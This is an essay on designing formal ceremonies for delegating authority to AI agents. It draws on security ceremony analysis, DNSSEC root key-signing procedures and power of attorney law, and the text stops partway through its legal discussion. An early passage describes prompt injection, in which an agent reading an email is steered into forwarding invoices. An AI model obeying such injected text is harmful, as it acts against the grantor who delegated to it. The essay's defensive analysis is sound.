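# Formal ceremonies for delegating authority from people to AI agents

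## What a ceremony is and why delegation needs one

Delegation means giving another party the authority to act in one's place. Employers delegate to clerks, and homeowners to property managers. By 2026 people were also delegating to AI agents, programs built on language models that can read a person's mail, spend their money and change their files. Much of this is ordinary consumer business. For example, Booking.com's agent Lola books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, as Dent reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). Any such arrangement needs a procedure that fixes what authority is handed over, how long it lasts and how the person can take it back. Security engineers call a procedure a ceremony when people as well as computers take part in it and its design includes what the people see, say and do.

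The simplest delegation has three parties. The grantor is the person or organisation whose authority is being delegated. The agent is the AI system that chooses and carries out actions for the grantor. The service, such as a bank, a mail provider or a shop, must decide whether to honour the agent's request. The grant is the recorded act by which the grantor gives the agent authority.

A grant of authority depends on the service as well as the grantor and the agent, because the service can refuse to deal with the agent. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines said that it would block AI agents from booking tickets for travellers, so an agent cannot buy a seat from the airline even if a customer has given it full permission. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that the airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal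 rules. Vasile's *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (2026) reports that it also cited data privacy.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. If asked to arrange a meeting, it lists the steps, and the user then "become[s] its hands", as Granados put it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), opening the calendar and sending the mail one step at a time. Tools remove this work by giving the model operations it can trigger. A tool call is a short structured message with the operation's name (such as "send_email" or "transfer_funds") and its details. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from. The model then proposes the next call. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, describes this loop and concludes that nobody fixes the sequence of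 calls in advance. A grantor who gives approval at the start is therefore approving actions that have not yet been decided.

Most agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its developers compare to a USB-C port, one shape of plug for many devices. For example, a mail provider that runs an MCP server publishes a list of its tools, and any AI application that follows the standard can fetch the list and call the tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

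In this loop, whatever a tool returns enters the same context as the grantor's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell commands from data. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can therefore try to steer it, which is called prompt injection. For example, an agent that was only supposed to look up a date in the grantor's inbox might read a message containing the sentence "forward the last ten invoices to this address" and do it. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has the authority to send the invoices, and the mail provider receives a valid request.

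A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but not that they read it.

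A token is a digital credential that an agent presents to a service as proof of a grant. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use, like cinema tickets. *Back to the Future*, a post by two engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs, where other people or programs can find and use them.

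### Ellison's definition

The word "ceremony" in this sense comes from Jesse Walker, an engineer at Intel. Udell (2005) recounted that Walker's colleague Carl Ellison adopted it in a design document for home networks, which contains the remark "Humans don't have network interfaces". Ellison explained the idea at length in a 2007 paper, whose abstract appeared in Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis*.

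In computing, a protocol is a set of rules for messages between computers. Protocols have always also depended on steps that people perform, such as comparing two codes, recognising the right web address, or carrying a key across the room on a memory stick. Designers customarily labelled these steps "out-of-band", meaning outside the channel that the protocol describes, and assumed that they went well. Ellison's ceremony is a protocol without that assumption. People are nodes of the network alongside the computers, and the links between nodes include screens, speech and the passing of physical objects that carry data. Because nothing is out-of-band, the designer has to analyse the person's step with the same care as the encryption.

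Udell gives an everyday example. Doug Kaye had called for a protocol that would let people negotiate permissions for audio recordings on the spot. In response, Kim Cameron, then Microsoft's identity architect, proposed a script for the parties to read aloud, including the event's title and a system-generated identifier, so that the recording itself contains the contract. Both the spoken words and the identifier are messages in the ceremony.

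The designer of a ceremony can program its computer nodes but has to learn how its human nodes behave by observing them. Ellison modelled a person as a state machine, whose next step depends on its current state and the latest input, but accepted that only empirical research could fill in the model and that the entries would have to be probabilities. For instance, people asked to compare two long values are likely to compare only part of them.

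Bella and Coles-Kemp (2011), in *Seeing the full picture*, thought that this did not go far enough. They objected that Ellison treated watching people as something that happens outside the analysis. They cited phishing experiments by Karlof and colleagues, in which people reasoned about what to do in so many ways that even a probabilistic model predicted their behaviour badly. Their own example was Amazon's checkout. Shoppers could put off registering but had to do so to finish a purchase, so they might choose a weak password in passing without realising that it would protect their stored card number. The encryption worked throughout, but the security design relied on shoppers to protect a card while they were trying to buy something. Bella and Coles-Kemp argue that attackers exploit this kind of gap. Their objection seems right, and if anything it strengthens Ellison's demand, because it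 shows that people need to be watched while they are trying to do something else.

It also follows, as Ellison writes in the abstract, that "some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure." If the design never gives the person the one fact the decision depends on, being careful will not help.

### The login that works and still fails

Ellison showed this with the most familiar ceremony on the web, logging in over HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. *Ceremony Analysis*, by Radke, Boyd and colleagues, retraces the example step by step. With a bank as the website, the steps are as follows.

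1. An attacker sends the user a link that combines the bank's name with the address of the attacker's own machine.
2. The user's software displays the name and not the address. The user recognises the bank and clicks.
3. The browser opens an encrypted connection to the attacker's machine and checks its certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to an address. The certificate is genuine, for the attacker's address.
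4. The attacker's machine opens its own encrypted connection to the real bank and relays the bank's pages to the user.
5. The user types a login name and password. The attacker's machine decrypts them, keeps a copy, encrypts them again and sends them on to the bank, which lets it in.

Both connections are sound. Nobody broke any encryption, and a mathematical proof that HTTPS is secure would still hold. Radke and colleagues conclude that the protocol is intact but the ceremony is "fatally flawed". The user had to decide whether this was the bank's machine without ever seeing the address on the screen.

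Showing the address would not have been enough either. Ellison asked whether anyone had taught the user beforehand which address belongs to the bank, since a person can't judge an address without something to compare it with. Browser makers later tried certificates that carry more information about a site's owner. When Radke's team had people log their security decisions for a week, no participant based a decision on that extra information.

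Most participants relied on the padlock symbol when they dealt with banks and shops, but the same researchers found a product in which the padlock was misleading. Opera Mini, a browser for mobile phones, sent all traffic through its maker's servers, which decrypted each page to compress it. The phone still displayed a padlock, so users who had learned from other browsers that a padlock means nobody in between can read the page wrongly concluded that the same was true here.

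According to Radke and colleagues, a person who can reach a goal only by going through a security decision will take that route. Designers of approval screens for agents should take this into account, because an "Allow" button between a traveller and a booked flight is such a decision, even before repeated prompts reduce the traveller's attention. Radke and colleagues also note that an analysis holds for only one context of use. The same protocols in a slightly different context make a new ceremony, which needs its own analysis. Agents change context often. Under MCP, for example, a server's list of tools may change after the user has connected to it, so approval given to a calendar with three tools may later have to cover one with five.

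The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the human step out-of-band. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The same page leaves the form of any user interaction to the application. The protocol's overview is more strictly worded and calls for explicit consent before any tool runs, but it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. A message format cannot make anyone read a screen, so one application can show its user every call in full and another can show almost nothing while both exchange valid MCP messages. Judging whether a delegation is safe therefore requires looking at the application's ceremony.

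### What delegation is not

Three neighbouring acts look enough like delegation that products often let one of them stand in for it.

Identification is proving who you are. Passkeys, the cryptographic keys that are replacing passwords, do this well, and their standard also calls its steps ceremonies. But an airline can be certain which company's agent is requesting a ticket and still not know whether any traveller wanted one, or at what price. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST paper that put questions to industry in February 2026, asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent and, under a separate heading, how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action.

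An instruction tells the agent what the grantor wants. The agent receives "Find me something cheap for Thursday", but the airline and the card company don't. If the agent's token permits more than the instruction asked for, nothing outside the agent enforces the instruction. However careful the instruction, the grantor is then relying on the model to behave well, which prompt injection attacks try to prevent.

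The quick way to delegate authority to an agent is to give it a password, and NIST reports that this has become common. The agent can then do everything the account allows. The service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, in which case its records will attribute the agent's actions to the customer, and a bank can't use them to prove who ordered a payment. Taking the authority back means changing the password, which also cuts off every other person and program that used it. NIST's engineers do not expect warnings to stop people from sharing passwords, and they write that the secure method will also have to be the easy one for consumers.

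A real delegation lets the service establish three separate facts: whose authority this is, who is exercising it, and within what limits.

### A trip for $600

Suppose a person has to attend a two-day meeting in another city and asks an agent to book flights and a hotel for no more than $600 in total. The dates and address are in an invitation somewhere in the person's email, and the calendar shows which evening the person can leave. A payment card will cover the cost. The task would take a human assistant half an hour, and it involves at least five services: the mail provider, the calendar provider, an airline, a hotel and the card issuer.

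Part of this has already happened. On 12 November 2026 Travelport, a travel technology company, announced with Mastercard and two smaller firms that an agent had found, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight in a live transaction. This was a demonstration, not yet a product. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes the arrangement. The card number stayed in a separate vault and never reached the agent. The traveller approved the booking and the amount before payment, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the transaction, so a payment that did not match would not go through. Any later purchase would need a new approval.

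This is a good ceremony for the flight. The mailbox is harder, because reading a message has no price or amount that a computer could match against an approval. The ceremony for the whole trip has to settle six questions.

1. Who is acting, and for whom? The airline needs both names. If the agent hands the hotel search to a second agent, the hotel needs to know whether that one counts too.
2. What may the agent do? This is the scope of the grant: the actions, objects and limits that it covers. Finding one invitation may require access to the whole mailbox, and permission to read is not permission to send. Even the $600 is less exact than it looks. If it caps each purchase and not the total, two bookings at $400 both pass.
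3. How long does the authority last? An end set in advance is the grant's expiry. The booking may take ten minutes, which argues for a short life. But if the airline cancels the flight on the morning of departure, the grantor will wish that the agent still had the power to rebook.
4. How can the grantor end it early? This is revocation, and the difficulty is whom to tell. Stopping the agent does not cancel a token that someone has copied, and by then the agent may have bought a ticket that nobody will refund.
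5. When must the agent ask again? A confirmation is a person's yes or no to a particular action or plan after the grant. A non-refundable fare of $590 is within the limit and leaves $10 for the hotel, so most people would want to hear about it first. They would not want to hear about each of the forty calendar look-ups and fare searches that came before.
6. What record remains? If a charge of $740 turns up on the card statement, the grantor, the airline and the card issuer will each want to know what the grantor approved, and a log that only the agent's maker keeps will not satisfy all of them.

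## Key-signing ceremonies: authority exercised before witnesses

Four times a year, a group of people meets in a guarded building in the United States to use a single private key on which the protection of internet names against forgery depends. Each ceremony leaves a record that anyone can inspect. It also delegates authority by authorising another organisation's key for the next three months.

### What the key signs

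The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Computers called resolvers look names up, starting at the top of the directory, called the root. The root lists where to find .com, .org and the other top-level domains. The original DNS had no defence against forged answers. DNSSEC, a later set of extensions, added digital signatures. The operator of each level uses these to vouch for the key of the level below.

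No higher authority vouches for the DNS root. Guðmundsson, a Cloudflare engineer who served as one of the ceremony's officers, writes that trust in the root is therefore assumed instead of derived, and that the ceremony exists to justify the assumption. Resolvers keep a copy of the root's public key, called the trust anchor, and check everything else against it.

Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data, explains that the root has two working keys, held by different organisations. Verisign holds the zone signing key, which it replaces every quarter. It uses this key to sign the root's entries, such as the one for .com, whenever the data change. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds the key signing key through IANA, its department for managing the root. IANA uses this key only to sign the list of keys, which certifies the zone signing key.

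### An afternoon in El Segundo

ICANN keeps copies of the key signing key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place in Culpeper on 30 April, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) took place in El Segundo on 12 August, scheduled from 1 to 5 p.m. Verisign's description and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) together give the order of events.

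1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys that it wants signed for the next quarter.
2. On the day, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. Neither may be there alone. Two safe controllers, who each know the combination of only one safe, open the two safes.
3. Staff take out the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the private key and never connects to a network. Those present check the seals and serial numbers of the tamper-evident bags around the equipment.
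4. Three crypto officers, who come from outside the organisations involved, open their safe deposit boxes. Each box needs the officer's own metal key and a guard key that the administrator holds. Inside are smart cards, and the officers' cards activate the module.
5. Staff start a laptop from a DVD, so that nothing left over from earlier use can affect it, and load Verisign's file from a USB stick. The laptop displays the file's fingerprint, a short value computed from its contents, as 32 ordinary words.
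6. A Verisign representative shows proof of identity and employment, then reads the words aloud from Verisign's own copy. Everyone in the room compares them with the screen.
7. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. Staff switch the module off and lock it away, and IANA sends the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day.

Ellison expected people to compare only part of a long value. The sixth step addresses that weakness well, since a room full of people listening to "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur" is more likely to catch a difference than one person checking 64 letters and digits. But the comparison establishes only that the file on the laptop is the one Verisign prepared. If Verisign had put the wrong key into the file, the words would still match.

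IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the PIN for the crypto officers' cards, which is 11223344 for every card. Because anyone can look it up, the PIN provides no protection, and control depends on who holds the cards and the metal keys. The cards stay in the building, while the officers take the metal keys with them when they leave. The officers must also remain present while the module is active.

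Staff write the script in advance, and witnesses initial and time each step as it happens. For the August ceremony, IANA posted both the proposed script and the annotated one, so anyone can compare what staff planned with what they did. It also posted footage from three audit cameras, the logs of the laptop and the module, and a recording of the livestream. External auditors also attend. ICANN (2024) reported that the accounting firm RSM had found no exceptions in the management of the key, the fourteenth clean audit in a row. These audits test whether staff followed the controls, so a clean result doesn't show that the controls are the right ones.

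### Three of seven

A quorum rule, often written "M of N", requires at least M of the N keyholders to act together. For the root, activating the module takes three of seven keyholders. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five of them.

Suppose each of the seven officers has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. There are 35 ways to pick three people from seven, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.36%. The chance that three or more are corrupt is 0.38%, roughly one in 270, compared with one in twenty for a single keyholder.

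Raising M, the number of officers required, would make theft even harder but would also raise the risk that too few officers attend. If each of seven officers independently has a 10% chance of missing the date, a ceremony requiring all seven would fail more than half the time, while one requiring any three would fail about once in 5,700 attempts.

Corrupt officers would also need staff to collude with them. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) counts at least seven people in four roles: the administrator, the internal witness, the two safe controllers and the three officers. Dividing a task so that no one person or role can complete it is called separation of duties. ICANN puts the chance of a complete corrupt group at less than one in a million, again assuming a 5% dishonesty rate. If two people can fill each of the four staff posts, the chance that at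 least one of the pair is corrupt is 9.75%. Multiplying the probabilities for all four posts by the officers' 0.38% gives about one in three million, which is consistent with ICANN's figure.

That multiplication is valid only if the people fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a government order or a blackmailer, corrupts them all at once, the risk becomes about one in a hundred, and the other figure hardly matters. IANA guards against this by drawing the officers from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. The administrator and the internal witness, however, are staff. If pressure on the operator corrupted all four inside posts, the only remaining defence would be the officers, with their one in 270 chance of failure.

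### Locks, a pandemic and one country

Most of the practical failures have kept ceremonies from being held as planned. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community representative who attends the ceremonies recalls a safe lock that failed and caused a two-day delay. (APNIC is the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.) Each ceremony ends with a review, and most of the changes are small, such as adding a plastic shield to hide the contacts of a memory card.

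The pandemic was a harder test because almost nobody could travel. Remote attendance replaced the in-person ceremonies for a time, and *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) dates the return to normal to 2022. In April 2020 IANA also changed its policy to provide for signing further ahead when there is reasonable doubt that later ceremonies can take place. This keeps the root running, but staff must lock away a stock of valid signatures until they fall due.

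The same community representative has a more basic objection, which is that both sites are in the United States. Having two sites protects against an earthquake in California, but not against an American government that closes the buildings or keeps foreign officers out. The post suggests adding a site, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. The objection is sound, because a border closure would affect the officers together, and having seven from different organisations does not help reach a quorum if none of them can get in.

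### Replacing the root key

Replacing the key signing key is much harder than using it, because its public half is stored in resolvers worldwide that ICANN does not run. A resolver that has only the old key when the new one comes into use will reject genuine answers, and its users will lose access to sites and mail.

The solution is a long overlap between the old and new keys. IANA publishes the new key in a list signed with the old one, and resolvers that follow the automatic procedure begin a waiting period. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the rule that a resolver must wait at least 30 days, so that it has seen the new key in at least two valid lists before accepting it. The wait also gives the key's owner time to notice an impostor.

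ICANN first tried to replace the root key-signing key in 2017 but postponed the change for a year because resolvers sent contradictory signals about which keys they held. The change went through on 11 October 2018. The community had agreed in advance how much disruption would justify going back to the old key, and ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) found nothing close to that threshold.

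The second replacement also had a false start. Wessels and Arends explain that staff generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer no longer supported the hardware modules and the key would have outlasted them. Staff generated another key on new hardware in April 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the key's publication in the root to 11 January 2025 and its first use for signing to 11 October 2026. By July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it.

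At the August ceremony, the participants produced signatures for several possible outcomes. The published logs cover one set for moving to the new key, others for backing out, and one for extending the existing phase. Anyone who had to reverse the change in October could therefore use signatures made calmly in August, in front of witnesses.

They did not need to. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the changeover had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter's report from the first days, found some local outages but no large ones. An administrator described mail piling up on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, which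 could no longer look up signed domains. The owner of an ASUS router reported that its built-in software contained only the old key.

The old key was still a valid trust anchor in early December 2026. IANA plans to publish it as revoked on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March, but some machines will keep it even then. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still hold the root's first key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. An organisation that replaces the key behind its agents' grants will have the same problem on a smaller scale, because every bank or supplier that checks those grants has to switch to the new key, and the organisation can't update their software for them.

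### What carries over to agents

Separation of duties carries over well if the parties really are separate. A company can require one employee to request a higher spending limit for an agent and another to approve it. Replacing the approvers with more AI agents is much weaker. Seven copies of one model are close to a single officer with seven keys, because a prompt injection that fools one copy will probably fool the others. The rule is also stronger when something outside the agent enforces it. At the root, the hardware module stays inactive until three cards have been inserted, whatever anyone in the room wants. Telling an agent to wait for two approvals doesn't constrain it in this way, but using a bank that refuses payments without two signatures does.

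The script is useful at the root because staff know every step in advance, so any departure stands out. It suits an agent's work poorly, because the agent has no fixed list of steps and the grantor may want it to depart from the plan, for instance when a flight has sold out. The grant itself can still follow a script that sets out who reads the limits aloud, who checks the account number and who signs.

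Witnesses need to be able to judge what they are attesting to. The people in El Segundo can hear whether 32 words match and see whether a bag has been cut. Three directors watching an agent compare suppliers would see text scrolling past and could honestly attest to very little of it, but they could attest to a one-page grant that names an account, a list of payees and a spending limit.

Agents can easily log their actions, but few people would want a public record of their email, and a log with thousands of lines will mostly go unread until something has gone wrong. It is still worth copying ICANN's practice of putting the record outside the operator's control. Once outsiders have downloaded the film and logs, ICANN can't quietly rewrite them. A company could get a similar effect by giving its auditor and its bank a signed copy of each major grant of authority when it makes the grant.

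All of this depends on the ceremony being rare. People travel to it and give it their full attention for an afternoon, which they could not do every day. If an agent took 1,000 actions in an hour and each needed a four-hour ceremony, that hour of work would require 4,000 hours of ceremonies, about two working years. Ten-second ceremonies would still take nearly three hours in total, and would leave out most of the checks that made the ceremony worth holding.

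### Acts that could bear a ceremony

The root zone's designers dealt with the difference in pace by using two keys. At the infrequent ceremonies, participants use one key to certify the other, which is used more often, and set the dates when it is valid. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and the participants sign a list of keys for each slot in one ceremony. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so signatures for neighbouring slots overlap. Verisign can then publish the root zone for the whole quarter without calling the officers back.

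An organisation could do the same with its master credential, the key that all its agents' tokens depend on for their validity. A thief with that key could do great harm by issuing tokens for any agent, and people can schedule its creation or replacement. It would therefore be proportionate to require a quorum of officers from different departments, a script, an outside witness and a sealed backup. The master credential would certify a lesser key for a limited period, and that key would issue the daily tokens.

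Authority over very large sums may also justify a ceremony. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers up to $2 million a day. Three of five directors could meet once a quarter to approve the account, the payees and the limit, and the bank could refuse any grant without their three signatures. The agent would then make ordinary payments without further meetings. A single transfer of $50 million might need its own quorum, because such transfers are rare and the company may never recover one sent to the wrong account. The full ceremony makes no sense for a household's grocery budget, because few people could find seven independent friends to approve it and they could survive losing the money.

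Even for the company, the ceremony would settle only who may act and within what limits. The officers in El Segundo never examine the entries that Verisign will sign during the quarter, so a wrong address for .com would still receive a valid signature. According to ICANN, its staff guard against such errors in a separate daily routine, validating each change request from a domain's operator before Verisign carries it out. An agent that pays suppliers under a properly witnessed grant likewise needs a check on each payment, and a quorum of directors could not do this fast enough.

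## Power of attorney: authority that others must recognise

A power of attorney is a document in which one person gives another the legal authority to act for them. The officers in El Segundo certify a key for resolvers that already trust the root, but a power of attorney must be accepted by a stranger, typically a bank clerk who has met neither party and did not see the grantor sign. Much of the law therefore concerns what that clerk may safely believe.

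In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006. The Uniform Law Commission drafted it as a model for the states, and more than half have enacted it, often with changes. England and Wales have the lasting power of attorney, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The person who grants the power is called the "principal" in American statutes and the "donor" in English ones. The person who receives it is called the "agent" or the "attorney", and does not have to be a lawyer.

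### Signing and registering

The grantor must have mental capacity when signing. English law presumes that adults have it. A person lacks capacity for a given decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate a choice. Someone may therefore have the capacity to choose a trusted daughter as holder but not to manage a share portfolio.

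Under the Uniform Act, the grantor signs the document or directs someone else to sign it in the grantor's presence. The Act does not require a notary, but a grantor who does not use one may find that nobody will accept the document. The law presumes a signature is genuine if a notary has certified it, and the Act's protections for banks apply only to a power with such a certificate. The notary checks who is signing but not whether the grantor understands the document.

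English law has stricter requirements. A certificate provider must certify that the grantor understands the power and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to obtain it. The provider must be either a professional, such as a doctor, or someone who has known the grantor well for at least two years. Close relatives and the proposed holder can't fill this role. The holder must also sign to accept the duties. Nobody can use the document until the Office of the Public Guardian registers it, which happens after a waiting period for objections.

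The certificate provider checks whether the person understands the authority they are giving. The root ceremony does not need this check, and most computer ceremonies leave it out. It is a modest safeguard, since one conversation may not uncover months of pressure at home.

It is hard to tell from official figures how often holders abuse their powers. American states generally keep no register of ordinary powers, so nobody knows how many exist or what share of holders steal. The Office of the Public Guardian keeps a register and counts the concerns it receives and the investigations it opens, but those counts also cover court-appointed deputies, and a concern is only an allegation. Neither country's records include thefts that no relative notices.

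### General authority and its exceptions

The Uniform Act comes with a form that lists subjects such as land, bank accounts, insurance and taxes. The grantor initials the ones they want, and each set of initials incorporates about a page of statutory detail on what the holder may do. A grantor can instead write that the holder has authority to do all acts that the grantor could do.

Even with those words, the document must expressly allow the holder to make gifts, change who inherits a pension or life insurance policy, create or amend a trust, or delegate the power to somebody else. The form lists these acts under a separate warning that they could greatly reduce the grantor's property or change who receives it at death. English law similarly requires express permission for the holder to refuse life-sustaining treatment, and it limits gifts to reasonable ones on customary occasions such as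 birthdays.

Most of these acts could enrich the holder or undo the grantor's plans, and everyday management seldom requires them, so excluding them by default rarely hinders an honest holder. The same approach would suit a grant to an AI agent. A general permission to "handle my travel" could exclude gift vouchers and transfers of air miles to other people, unless the grantor added them separately.

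The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015), another model law that most states have adopted, also requires express words for access to email. A mail provider must disclose the content of the grantor's messages to a holder only if the power specifically grants authority over that content. A holder with general authority over land could therefore sell the grantor's house without being able to read their email. The dates for the $600 trip are in an email, so mailbox access is one of the powers that deserve a separate question.

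### Durable and springing powers

Under the older common law, a power of attorney ended when the grantor lost capacity, which was often when the family needed it. A durable power continues after that point, and the Uniform Act makes every power durable unless the document provides otherwise.

A springing power takes effect only when a stated event occurs, usually the grantor's incapacity. This appeals to people who don't want to hand over authority yet, but somebody has to establish that the event has happened, and bills can go unpaid in the meantime. Under the Uniform Act, a doctor or psychologist decides whether the grantor is incapacitated if the grantor has named nobody else. In England, a holder can use a health and welfare power only once the grantor lacks capacity, but can use a financial power as soon as it is registered if the grantor wishes.

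Springing authority might work better for agents than for families. A grantor could give an agent the power to rebook a flight only if the airline cancels it, and the airline's notice would settle whether the condition had been met. Durable authority is more troubling. An agent that kept paying bills after its grantor developed dementia would be useful, but the one person able to notice its mistakes would have stopped checking. When the holder is human, the law imposes duties on them and lets relatives ask a court to review their conduct.

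### What the holder owes

Whatever the document's terms, the Uniform Act requires the holder to act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the grantor's reasonable expectations as far as the holder knows them, or otherwise act in the grantor's best interest. Other duties, including loyalty, ordinary care and keeping records of all money received and spent, apply unless the grantor waives them. A holder who breaks the rules must restore the value of the lost property and may have to pay the grantor's legal costs.

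The duty to follow the grantor's expectations matters most for what can go wrong with AI agents. A holder with authority over a bank account can validly withdraw all the money, and the bank is right to pay it out. The holder may still be in breach of duty if the grantor expected the money to be spent on groceries and gas bills. Overreach of this kind, where the document permits an action that the grantor did not ask for, is an old legal problem. The law deals with it through a claim against the holder afterwards, which works only if the holder can be sued.

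### The end of a power

A power ends when the grantor dies or revokes it, on a date set in the document, or when its purpose is complete. It also ends if the only holder dies, resigns or loses capacity. If the holder is the grantor's spouse, a divorce petition normally ends the authority too. Unless the document sets a limit, a power does not expire with age, so one signed in 2006 is just as valid in 2026. Under the Uniform Act, a new power cancels an older one only if it expressly says so. People can therefore have several powers in force, including some they have forgotten.

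Suppose the grantor revokes the power on Monday and tells the holder but forgets to tell the bank. On Wednesday the holder withdraws $5,000. Under the Uniform Act, the revocation has no effect on a person who acts in good faith without actually knowing of it, so the bank does not have to refund the money. England's Powers of Attorney Act 1971 also protects a person who deals with the holder without knowing of the revocation. The grantor must recover the $5,000 from the holder, if the holder still has it.

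Without this rule, no cautious bank would accept a power of attorney, because every payment would depend on whether the grantor had changed their mind. The rule puts the risk on the grantor, which looks harsh, but the grantor can remove it most easily, by writing to the bank. This reasoning changes with software, because a service can check whether a token is still valid before each payment. This is covered in the later discussion of revocation.

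### Actual and apparent authority

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, distinguishes two grounds on which one person's act can bind another. A human agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the grantor has communicated to them, that the grantor wants the act done. They have apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes they have authority, and this belief can be traced to something the grantor said or did.

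In the trip example, suppose first that the assistant is human. The grantor privately tells her to spend no more than $600 in total, and writes to the hotel: "My assistant makes my bookings. Please deal with her directly." She buys a flight for $400 and then reserves a room for $340, bringing the total to $740. She had no actual authority to book the room, because she knew it would exceed the limit. But the hotel did not know about the limit and relied on the grantor's letter, so she had apparent authority and the grantor must pay. The grantor can then claim the loss from her.

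If the grantor had never contacted the hotel and the assistant had merely assured it that she could book, the hotel could not charge the grantor, because no one can create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. It might sue the assistant, though, for claiming authority she lacked.

If an AI agent takes her place, the $600 limit is in an instruction that only the model receives, while the hotel receives a token. If the grantor approved a token with a limit of $1,000 per purchase, that token is the grantor's communication to the hotel, and the hotel acts reasonably in accepting the $340 booking. A court would probably make the grantor pay, though it might have to reason by analogy because the Restatement's rules are about persons. The grantor would probably also have to pay for a booking that a stranger caused by prompt injection, as long as the hotel had no part in it and no reason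 for suspicion. A limit therefore counts against the hotel only if the grantor puts it where the hotel can read it.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. An assistant dismissed on Friday can still bind her employer to a contract with a hotel on Saturday if nobody has told the hotel about her dismissal. A deleted agent whose token still works presents the same risk.

### The argument that an agent cannot hold a power

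The argument against giving an AI agent a power of attorney has three premises.

1. The holder must be a person. The Uniform Act defines the holder as a person, which includes companies and other legal entities. A lasting power can go only to an adult individual or, for financial matters, to a trust corporation, a type of company authorised to act as trustee. An AI system is none of these. The Restatement's commentary addresses the point directly: a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and is an instrument of whoever uses it.
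2. The holder must owe duties. The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one in which a party must put another's interests first, and to which both have consented. Developers can train a model to behave loyally. It still owes nothing, because the law has no way to place an obligation on it.
3. The holder must be answerable. Banks may ask a holder to certify facts under penalty of perjury, and courts may order repayment. An AI agent has no money to repay and cannot go to prison.

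The argument is sound as an account of present law. The first premise is the easiest to attack in principle, since legislatures decide who counts as a person and have long included companies. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), proposed that the law could recognise programs as agents capable of binding their users without making them persons in every respect. Another idea is to put the AI system in charge of a limited liability company and appoint the company, which might satisfy the definition in the United States. But a company without assets could no more repay the grantor than the software could, so the third premise matters most. Any reform that gave agents legal status without assets or insurance would leave the grantor with no one able to repay a loss.

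### The agent as an instrument

One reply is that no power of attorney is needed, because the agent's acts are the grantor's own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), in force in every US state except New York, takes this approach. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each one. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew its terms. In their comments, the drafters compared the program to a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but they also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt.

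This covers the flight well, since the airline has a contract with the traveller and nobody needs to ask what the software intended. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to a business in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline suggested that it was not responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares from its website's chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

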